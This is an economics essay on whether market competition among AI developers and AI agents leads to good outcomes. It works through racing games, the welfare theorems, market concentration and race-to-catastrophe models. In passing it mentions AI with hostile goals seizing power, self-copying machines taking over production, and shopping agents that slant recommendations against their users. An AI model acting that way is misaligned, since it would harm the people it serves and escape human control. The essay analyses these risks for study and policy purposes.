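# Can competitive markets be trusted with transformative AI?

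## What is the dispute about?

The dispute is about whether market competition, which has accompanied a long rise in living standards, would still lead to good outcomes once AI systems do most of the work in an economy. Some of the doubters favour markets almost everywhere else, so the dispute doesn't follow the usual divide between supporters and opponents of markets.

James Miller is one of them. He has a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago and wrote a free-market textbook. In his essay *Adam Smith meets AI doomers* (2024), he explains why he trusts markets in general but not with transformative AI. ("Doomer" is slang for someone who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe.) He trusts markets for the reason Smith gave. Bakers who make better or cheaper bread earn more, so self-interest leads them to feed strangers they have no special concern for.

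That works as long as what pays the baker also serves everyone else, and Miller describes cases where it fails. If the bakery is noisy, the neighbours can bargain with the baker. If its smoke covers a city, there are too many people to bargain, but a city government can step in, and the clean air of most rich cities suggests that governments manage this fairly well. Smoke that drifts around the world needs agreements between governments, which are much harder to get. If the harm also comes decades later, politicians have little reason to care. Miller places the risk of an AI catastrophe in a final case, where people also disagree about whether the smoke does any harm and few politicians understand how it works.

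Miller then argues that competition makes things worse. Rivals overtake a firm that slows down, and an engineer who resigns on principle can be replaced by somebody nearly as good. Everyone involved could believe they were heading for disaster and be willing to give up wealth to avoid it, yet still carry on. This is more convincing for the engineer than for the chief executive. One reader asked in a comment on the essay why a chief executive who feared for his own life would keep putting money into more capable models. Miller also addresses people who already think that smarter-than-human AI would be very dangerous, and he gives nobody else a reason to think so.

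### The basic terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most people take it to mean something far smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars. A program that halves the time an accountant spends on tax returns wouldn't count as transformative, but AI would count if it changed office work as much as factories changed spinning at home and then spread through the rest of the economy.

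Some economists define transformative AI more strictly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reserves the term for AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people. This definition is a poor starting point for asking whether people would keep their incomes, because it rules out most of the reasons they might.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, including buying, selling and negotiating, with little human direction. An ordinary chatbot can list cheap flights, while an agent can also choose one, negotiate a room price with the hotel's AI agent, and pay.

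An *externality*, such as the bakery's noise, is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the price doesn't reflect it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a car with faulty brakes. The buyer bears some of the risk and might have paid more for a safer car, but a pedestrian in the car's path had no part in the sale.

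An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose one child has an apple but would rather have an orange, and another has an orange but would rather have the apple. Swapping would make both better off, so the outcome is Pareto efficient only after they swap. The standard is weaker than it sounds, however. If one child had grabbed both lunches and wanted to eat them, that would also be Pareto efficient, because nobody could feed the other child without taking food from the first.

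A *coordination failure* is an outcome that all parties would prefer to change but none can change alone. For example, when the front row at a concert stands up to see better, the row behind has to stand as well, and soon the whole hall is standing. Everyone is less comfortable and has the same view as before, but anyone who sits down can't see the stage.

Coordination failures among companies can be good for everybody else. Askell and colleagues give the example of price wars, where the companies would all prefer to keep prices up but fail to, and customers gain. So to show that a contest among AI companies harms outsiders, one has to show that it erodes something outsiders need, such as safety, and not only that the companies are stuck in a contest they all dislike.

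### A game with two developers

Suppose two *developers*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable AI models, each choose between caution and racing. A cautious developer finishes its safety tests before releasing a model, while a racing developer skips some of them to release first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) assigns numbers to a choice of this kind. The paper's numbers are mainly meant for rival countries, but they also work for two companies.

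| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 3 from caution and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from caution and 2 from racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is a coordination failure, since a developer that switches to caution alone drops from 2 to 0.

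Neither developer has to be greedy or reckless for this to happen. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit just as a kind of worst case, and they believe that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international means of slowing down. The signatories say that no single lab can slow down alone.

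Good intentions can even make matters worse. Felstead (2026) remarks in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. In the table, that belief lowers the number for staying cautious while the other side races. But values do matter, because they help set the numbers and so help determine which game the developers are playing. A developer that counted harm to strangers as its own loss might put a reckless victory at 2 instead of 4.

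The result is quite sensitive to such changes, though not always in the way one would expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, to reflect dangers such as war and loss of control over AI. Each side should still race, because racing yields 4 rather than 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other side races. Both sides therefore still have reason to race when the shared danger grows, as long as losing is worse.

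They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, arguing that being first may not bring lasting dominance, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. A now gets 3 from either choice if its rival is cautious, but if its rival races, A still gets 1 from racing and 0 from caution. A developer with any doubt that its rival will be cautious should therefore still race.

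For caution to have a real chance, the value of racing alone has to fall below 3. Say it falls to 2, and let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being cautious. Caution is then worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so caution is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. A's better choice now depends on how much it trusts B to be cautious. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, models the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and races in capability as a prisoner's dilemma.

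Mutual racing could also be worth less than losing. If racing alone is again worth 4 but mutual racing is worth −1, because it probably ends in catastrophe, the game becomes chicken. Each side would like to race alone but would rather give way than race against a determined rival. The frightened chief executive will therefore stop if he thinks a joint race would be worse for him than defeat and expects his rival to press on. He will carry on if he expects the rival to give way.

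Racing can also be fine if the risk of disaster is low enough. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both act unsafely and 1 each if both act safely, so without any risk of disaster, both do better when they race. Mutual safety gives the higher total payoff only if the risk that builds up from unsafe play can exceed about 13 per cent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that adjust their speed over time and also find that the level of risk determines whether they race or hold back.

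Much of the argument over AI competition is about payoffs, which nobody can observe directly and which can change. Drug companies, for example, also gain from being first, but Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies don't race to the bottom on safety is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs costly for the firms that sell them.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

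The game above bears on whether developers race too fast, which involves a handful of companies in the period before a model is released. People also worry that AI agents will compete in harmful ways after release, when very large numbers of them trade and bargain for different owners. A third worry is whether people will keep income and power when AI does the work. That depends largely on who owns the machines and whether anyone still needs human labour or consent, and the problem would arise even with only one developer in the world.

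The answers can differ. Suppose two developers race too fast and skip their safety tests, and one releases a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital network. People may still keep both their income and their power if every citizen holds a share in the AI companies and elections still decide who governs.

Suppose instead that a single careful developer spends ten years on testing. Its models do exactly what its customers want, which is to replace the staff of the companies they run. Wages collapse and the profits go to a few shareholders. This happens without a race or a malfunction, and the outcome could even be Pareto efficient, in the same way as the two stolen lunches.

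Competition between agents can be harmful without either of these. Thousands of fans might each send a thoroughly tested agent to buy concert tickets. Each agent has to send more requests than the others to have a chance, so the website crashes, the fans all pay for the extra computing, and the hall has no more seats than before. This can happen even if the developers took all the time they needed and nobody's wages are at stake.

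Researchers make similar distinctions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from AI. In one, AI with goals contrary to human values seizes power. In another, people gradually hand over power to AI with good *alignment*, the degree to which an AI pursues what the people it works for intend. They hold that the five risks rest on such different assumptions that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists loss of control under malfunctions and effects on the labour market under systemic risks.

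AI's effect on wages is uncertain even if we assume it will become very capable. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work.

The questions do affect one another. For instance, a fast race leaves governments less time to decide who should receive the income from AI. But evidence that labs are cutting corners doesn't show that wages will collapse, and governments could have a good plan for sharing out the wealth while the models are still unsafe.

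### The camps

Defenders of open competition expect it to spread the benefits of AI and to keep any one company or government from controlling it. They include libertarians, who hold that private property and voluntary exchange should govern nearly everything and that state coercion needs special justification. They also include many classical liberals, who favour markets but accept a limited state that supplies law and some public goods.

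Others accept markets in general but think competition over AI needs limits, because it can reward speed over safety. They want a *common rule*, meaning a limit on speed or a duty of safety that binds all competing developers at once. They would let companies compete freely within it.

Socialists hold that society should own or direct major productive assets, and that private profit should not decide how people use them. For them, the central issue is who owns the AI systems that do the work, and a rule about the pace of development would not change that.

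Critics of the present market also disagree about whether it has too much competition or too little. Miller fears it has too much and suggests that governments might let AI firms collude to slow down, although he admits that this could make the firms too powerful. By contrast, Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, called it a blessing that at least five leading labs keep overtaking one another.

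Miller's suggestion is now a practical matter. An agreement among competitors to stop developing products looks much like a restriction of output, which American antitrust law usually condemns outright, and Felstead thinks a court might treat a joint pause that way. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

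Those who fear too little competition objected to the request. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The plaintiffs in a lawsuit covered by AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) claim that four companies have already coordinated a slowdown, possibly harming their paying subscribers.

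Felstead notes that a law binding every developer would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for such a law in late 2026, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of small custom models can't.

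## What does a competitive market optimise, and do AI markets meet the conditions?

Adam Smith observed that a baker serves strangers by pursuing his own interest. Economists have turned this observation into two theorems about when competition gives good results. Kenneth Arrow published general proofs of these *welfare theorems* in 1951, and in 1954 he and Gérard Debreu set out the economic model that economists usually use to state them. Both theorems hold only under certain conditions, and AI makes several of these harder to meet.

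### The two theorems

The theorems concern a *competitive equilibrium*, a set of prices at which every firm maximises its profit, every person buys what they like best within their budget, and no good is in short supply. Each firm and person is too small to change the prices and takes them as given.

According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if everything people care about has a price, nobody's choices affect anyone else except through prices, and people always want a little more of something.

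To prove this, suppose some other arrangement could make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the market's prices, Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than she has, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least what they have. If one cost less, that person could have bought it and spent the leftover money on something even better. So the new baskets together cost more than all the income in the economy.

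That income is the value of what people own plus the profits of firms. Firms already make the largest profit possible at these prices, so no other way of running them would yield goods worth more. The new arrangement therefore needs more than the economy can supply.

The step about leftover money assumes that people always want more. *First Welfare Theorem* (2018), a university lecture, gives an example where this assumption fails. One of two people gets no benefit from any goods, but she still ends up with half of them because she is indifferent between trading and not trading. The other person would have benefited from her half, so the outcome isn't efficient.

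Conversely, by the second theorem, a competitive market can produce any Pareto-efficient outcome, however equal or unequal, if a government first transfers the right amount of wealth between people. This requires stronger assumptions, chiefly that people like mixtures of goods at least as much as extremes and that production has no large economies of scale. The transfers also mustn't depend on what people do, since a tax on wages, for example, discourages work. If these conditions hold, a society can choose how wealth is distributed and still use market prices to allocate goods efficiently.

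### Whose wants count, and how much

Efficiency leaves open who gets what, as with the two stolen lunches. In 1960 Takashi Negishi showed that, under conditions like those of the second theorem, a competitive market's outcome maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities (numbers for how well off each person is by their own judgement). Each person's weight is one divided by the utility they would get from an extra dollar. An extra dollar usually adds less to a rich person's utility than to a poor person's, so rich people usually have larger weights.

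The weights are easy to calculate if utility is the logarithm of consumption. Each doubling of consumption then adds the same amount to a person's utility, whether from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. If person *i* consumes *c*ᵢ, an extra dollar is worth 1/*c*ᵢ to them, so their weight is *c*ᵢ. When the weights are scaled to add up to one, each person's weight is their share of total consumption. In a single-period economy, where people spend all they have, this is also their share of wealth.

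The planner reaches the same answer. She has a total of *C* to hand out and wants to maximise the sum of *λ*ᵢ log *c*ᵢ, where *λ*ᵢ is person *i*'s weight. The sum is largest when an extra dollar would raise it by the same amount whoever received it, so *λ*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ is the same for everyone and *c*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*C*. If Ann has a weight of 0.2, the planner gives her 20 per cent of output, which is what the market gives her if she owns 20 per cent of the wealth.

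Suppose some people own only their labour and others own everything else. As AI takes over more work, the first group's share of income falls from 60 per cent to 5 per cent, so their combined weight falls from 0.60 to 0.05. If they make up four fifths of the population, the average owner goes from counting about 2.7 times as much as the average worker to counting 76 times as much.

This changes what firms produce. If workers spend a tenth of their income on bus fares and owners never take the bus, spending on buses falls from 6 per cent of all income to 0.5 per cent. Bus companies close routes, and the economy is still efficient in the sense of the first theorem, as it was before the change.

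A smaller weight doesn't have to mean a lower standard of living. Five per cent of an economy that has grown twelvefold buys as much as 60 per cent of the old one, so if the economy grew by more than that, the workers would be better off than before. Defenders of markets can fairly point out that transformative AI is supposed to bring growth on this scale.

The reply is weaker for things that AI can't make more of, such as land. If everyone has the same tastes, workers who used to occupy 60 per cent of the land now occupy 5 per cent, however much the rest of the economy grows. If people spend 30 per cent of their income on land, and their utility is again logarithmic in each good, the output of everything else has to grow about 35-fold, not 12-fold, before the workers are as well off as they were.

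### Effects that have no price

The first theorem fails if one person's consumption directly harms another. The same lecture gives an example, adapted here to firewood and bread. Ann starts with two logs and Ben with two loaves. Each person's utility from their own goods is their number of logs times their number of loaves, but the smoke from each log Ben burns reduces Ann's utility by one unit.

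At a price of one log per loaf, they trade until each has one log and one loaf. Ben's utility is 1, while Ann's is 1 minus 1 for the smoke, or 0. Suppose Ann then gives Ben 1/3 of a loaf for 1/4 of a log. Ben's utility is still 1 (3/4 × 4/3). Ann's is 5/4 × 2/3, minus 3/4 for the smoke, or 1/12. She is better off and he is no worse off, so the market outcome wasn't efficient.

Ann and Ben might strike this bargain by themselves, but an AI company's decisions, like smoke over a city, affect too many people for them all to negotiate. The largest externality would be a catastrophe. Some of the missing markets are impossible to set up. No insurer can sell a policy that pays out after human extinction, and people who aren't born yet can't bid for a safer future. Externalities can also be positive. A developer that publishes a good safety technique helps rivals who pay nothing for it, so developers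 have too little reason to look for such techniques.

### When software does the shopping

The theorems also assume that people choose what they prefer. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) examines what happens when an AI agent acts as a "proxy consumer", recommending or buying things on somebody's behalf. Such an agent can research products and compare prices with very little effort, which brings real markets closer to the Arrow-Debreu model. But nobody can specify in advance what they would want in every situation, just as nobody can write a contract that covers everything, so some gap will remain between what people want and what their agents buy.

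Because of this gap, people may get the wrong goods even if prices stay the same, just as if they had made a mistake themselves. If enough agents make mistakes, prices may also change and stop reflecting what people want.

Hadfield and Koh give two conditions that together prevent AI agents' errors from distorting prices. Markets have to be so large that each consumer barely affects the price, and the agents' errors have to be independent and average out to zero. Suppose a million households each want to spend $100 a month on coffee, and each household's agent typically spends about $10 too much or too little. If the errors are independent, total spending will typically be off by about $10,000 out of $100 million, or 0.01 per cent. If every agent overspends by $10, the total is 10 per cent too high, and the price of coffee may rise although nobody wants more of it. Producers then plant coffee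 where people would have preferred something else. The price no longer pools knowledge scattered among many people, which is the function Friedrich Hayek valued prices for.

The doubtful condition is that agents' errors are independent. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share its mistakes, and a few companies supply the most capable models. Hadfield and Koh also mention agents biased towards certain marketplaces and outsiders who manipulate agents' choices, both of which would push many purchases the same way. Even if the errors do cancel out, this protects only the price, and households still bear their own agents' mistakes, such as buying too much coffee.

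The errors can also outweigh the savings in time. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" look for partners for their owners. A clone can search an infinite pool of other clones but represents its owner slightly inaccurately. If enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. This result applies to matching, where small errors in many traits add up, and wouldn't carry over to buying a standard product such as printer paper. In a much bleaker model they cite, machines that copy themselves take over production and drive human consumption to zero.

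### Will a few companies control the market?

In a competitive equilibrium, no firm can set its own price. Strictly speaking, AI markets already fail this condition, because the makers of the most capable models can set theirs. But the harm depends on how much power over prices they have and whether they will gain more.

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models tend towards *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose it costs *F* to train a model and *c* to answer each query. One company can answer *Q* queries for *F* + *cQ*. Two companies that each train a model and split the queries together spend 2*F* + *cQ*. If competition pushes the price down to *c*, neither earns back its training costs. Companies would therefore train models only if they had some power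 over prices.

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes the most alarming version of this worry in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. In his scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of falling behind rival countries grant AI companies their own legal regime. This gives the companies an advantage in buying up others, and they absorb large parts of the economy, such as energy and logistics. They also become partners of the security services because of their military importance. Eventually, they could cut off a whole country from systems it depends on, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

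Carvalho thinks AI differs from earlier industries because the same system can do many kinds of mental work and can be sold anywhere in the world. The leading companies would thus control much of the world's "cognitive labor force". He calls the scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, and notes that the companies' control depends on how hard it is for others to catch up with the leading models.

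Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that catching up is easy. The first of their three main reasons is that training costs are small compared with the market. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train and that OpenAI's models cost around $5 billion to run, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. These figures are rough, and the training cost is speculation. The companies were also losing money at the time, which they attribute mainly to heavy investment in research and growth.

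Their second reason is that followers can build nearly as good a model for much less money. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a considerably better one, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the research that led to its cheaper method. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that others can now use DeepSeek's method without paying for that research.

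They also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that innovations halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months. They claim that a model as good as the leader's becomes cheap within six months, but this estimate supports a weaker claim. At Epoch's rate, a model that cost $1 billion would still cost almost $600 million six months later, and $125 million after two years. DeepSeek did better than the trend, which alone would have brought GPT-4's training cost down to about $16 million by the time V3 appeared. But a follower relying on the general trend would have to wait years for a large saving.

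A follower can also settle for a slightly weaker model. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error fell very slowly as its developers used more computing power. By their formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power gets an error only about 12 per cent higher. Goldstein and Salib conclude that new companies will be able to sell models almost as good as the best ones at much lower prices.

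This depends on what buyers use the models for. A slightly worse translation is usually good enough. But *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents also negotiate and bid against one another, where a small difference in ability may decide who wins. For example, a bank whose trading agent is slightly worse than its rival's may lose most of the important trades.

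The third reason concerns *network effects*, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. Opponents of AI monopolies fear that popular models will collect more data from their users, improve faster and so attract even more users. Goldstein and Salib answer that developers now make progress mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems in virtual environments and learns from what works, so the quality of those environments matters more than the number of users. Sharp and colleagues think this feedback loop could still occur with agents, because a dominant firm could use its proprietary data to improve them. But they also think cheap agents might let start-ups do work that used to take a large staff.

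The record so far supports Goldstein and Salib. In 2017 Google had the money and the computers, and it had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway. By March 2026, according to a report in The Information that Goldstein and Salib cite, OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion and Anthropic was narrowing the gap. The White House official who welcomed competition among at least five leading labs saw the same pattern. Barnett (2026) also finds significant competition in generative AI and little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage.

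Prices have fallen steeply too. OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) at its release in spring 2025. The more capable GPT-5 cost $1.25 that August. But the price of a finished job also depends on how many tokens it uses, and Sharp and colleagues note in August 2026 that complex tasks use more tokens and that better models usually cost more per token. They expect basic agents to be widely available but access to the most valuable uses to remain unequal.

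The evidence on how far *open-weight* models lag behind the best is also getting old. Developers publish these models for anyone to run, which limits what the leaders can charge. Goldstein and Salib put the lag at about six months, but the article they cite is from November 2024. The lag could lengthen if the leaders kept their best methods secret, or if their unreleased models sped up their own research.

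A competitive market in models can also depend on a monopoly supplier. If a single company sold all the chips, for example, it could take most of the profit from AI even if developers competed fiercely. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolistic or oligopolistic. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, though they note that Google's own chips now challenge Nvidia's former near-monopoly.

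Even if the market for models became concentrated, Goldstein and Salib would advise governments to do nothing for now. They cite work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, on how the prospect of temporary monopoly profits encourages companies to innovate. Patents rely on the same incentive. This is a good argument against forcing prices down to the cost of running a model, but it does little to address Carvalho's main concern, which is the companies' political power.

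### When only some of the conditions hold

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that a market which meets most of the conditions is not necessarily close to efficient, and that meeting one more does not always improve it. In their theory of the *second best*, if one condition fails and nobody can fix it, satisfying the others may make things worse.

A smoky bakery illustrates this. A loaf costs $2 to bake, and at a price of *P* dollars the town buys 10 − *P* loaves. Competing bakers charge $2 and sell 8 loaves. A monopolist makes the most profit by charging $6 and selling 4. The net benefit to the town is what the bread is worth to buyers, minus the cost of baking it and the damage done by the smoke.

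| Smoke damage per loaf | Competition | Monopoly | Competition with a tax equal to the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $24 | $20 | $24.50 |
| $4 | $0 | $8 | $8 |

Breaking up the monopoly helps the town if the smoke does less than $2 of damage per loaf. Above $2, the town is better off with the monopoly, because the monopolist's high price keeps the smoke down.

Miller suggests that governments might let AI companies collude to slow down. This makes sense if competition speeds up a dangerous activity, because a cartel might then reduce the danger. But a tax on smoke is at least as good as the monopoly in both rows, and it doesn't make the baker rich at the customers' expense. A rule that applies to all AI developers is meant to achieve the same result. The case for a cartel is therefore strongest if governments can't agree on such a rule or can't enforce one.

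Failures can also offset one another among AI shopping agents. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI adviser slants its recommendations, which leads a monopolist to lower its price. In another model, by Dai and Koh, agents make the wrong choices for their users, but prices fall enough as a result that the users can still be better off. A regulator who made these agents perfectly faithful could therefore leave users worse off.

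The theory does not justify regulation in general, since a rule that corrects one failure can worsen another. It also does not show that markets work badly. No real economy has ever met all the conditions, yet living standards have risen enormously. That record is better evidence for markets than the theorems are, but it comes from economies in which most people could sell their labour.

### What "well enough" can mean

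Whether a market optimises well enough depends on the standard. One standard is efficiency. With $1 of smoke damage per loaf, untaxed competition gives the town $24 out of a possible $24.50, or 98 per cent, and few people would bother with a tax. With $4 of damage per loaf, it gives the town nothing. AI that competes to translate documents may resemble the bakery that does $1 of damage, while AI that competes to find weaknesses in hospital networks may resemble the one that does $4.

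Fairness is a separate standard, because the sums above count a dollar's worth of bread equally whoever eats it. A town could reach its full $24.50 while its poorest families went hungry. The weight of 0.05 for most of the population reflects who owns what, which more competition won't necessarily change. The remedy suggested by the second theorem is to redistribute wealth, which requires someone able and willing to do it.

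A market can also be efficient on average without being safe. If bakers make too much bread one year, they can make less the next, and most of the case for markets rests on this kind of correction. But nobody can correct a mistake that nobody survives. Even a 1 per cent chance of such a mistake each year adds up to about 40 per cent over fifty years. Companies that quickly catch up with the leading developers keep AI cheap for buyers, but if one developer holds back a dangerous model, they may be selling a similar one within a few months.

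## Does competition between AI developers raise the risk of catastrophe?

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of races between AI developers, in which the first to finish gets a reward and each developer can gain by trading safety for speed. No such race has finished, so we can't use the models to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. They are more useful for identifying the assumptions under which competition is dangerous.

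### Winning by skipping precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20 per cent chance of causing one.

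A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's *enmity* towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's, and all of them choose the safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by 1/*μ* percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team also adds a percentage point of risk in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

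With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. With ten teams, the risk is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity between the ten teams lowers the risk back to 20 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens if the teams know more. The table gives the risk of disaster at *e* = 1, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 4 | 5 teams, *μ* = 4 | 2 teams, *μ* = 10 | 5 teams, *μ* = 10 |
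|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 8% | 33% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

The risk here is highest when every team's capability is public. At this level of enmity, the runner-up would drop almost all its precautions to win, so the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead. If it is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. Extra teams increase the risk because the top two are then likely to be closer together.

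Extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is large. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

The teams in this model choose their safety level only once. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *AI arms race* doubted that knowing about one's own progress would add to the danger, because a lab's leaders might spend far more on safety once they believed that their own work threatened humanity.

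### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

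In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why a firm might join the AI race despite the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it joined, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes a similar argument, mainly about rival countries. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) restates Tan's payoffs. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of building it, *π* the probability that it is safe, *D* the damage to each side if it isn't, and *S* the follower's share of the value.

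- The leader expects (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
- The follower expects *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The damage term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large the damage is.

Suppose AGI costs the leading developer 10 to build and is safe with a probability of 0.8. If it is safe, the follower gets a fifth of its value. If it isn't, both developers suffer damage of 100. Leading then beats following if AGI is worth more than about 21, but the leader expects a profit only if it is worth more than about 47. Tan calls the range between these values the "Suicide Region", because both developers try to lead even though the leader expects a loss. At a value of 30, for example, the leader expects to lose 10.8 and the follower 15.2. If the damage doubles to 200, the range grows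 to between about 21 and 78.

This argument assumes that a developer can't make the world safer by holding back, because its rival will build the same AI with the same precautions. If holding back gave safety researchers more time, it would reduce the expected damage, and the developer would have some reason to wait.

### When rivals can respond

Companies can also slow down, see what their rivals do and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can advance faster than a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, which rises steadily. While the leading firm is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this risk by *pacing*, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold.

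Suppose that a firm which races instead of pacing adds 20 percentage points a year to its own profit growth and takes 12 points off its rival's. If both race, each gains 8 points. To keep things simple, suppose the risk above the threshold is constant. Fudenberg and Koh's results then give three ranges of risk:

- **Below 8 per cent a year**, both firms racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its plan alone. Pacing for good is not.
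- **Between 8 and 20 per cent**, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and what each firm does depends on what it expects from the other.
- **Above 20 per cent**, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing forever isn't, because a firm on the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival raced on.

If the risk is low and two firms start level, a firm that races earns at least as much as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does. That is more than it would earn by pacing, so neither firm can credibly promise to pace.

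But "low" here is relative to the growth of profits. The firms would still race at a risk of 7 per cent a year, which adds up to about 50 per cent over ten years. Both earn more by racing, so this isn't a coordination failure between them. The loss falls on everyone else, whose lives don't enter into the firms' profits. Letting such firms collude, as Miller suggests, wouldn't slow them down, so they would need a rule from outside. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of the losses to society.

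In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can make this happen alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing.

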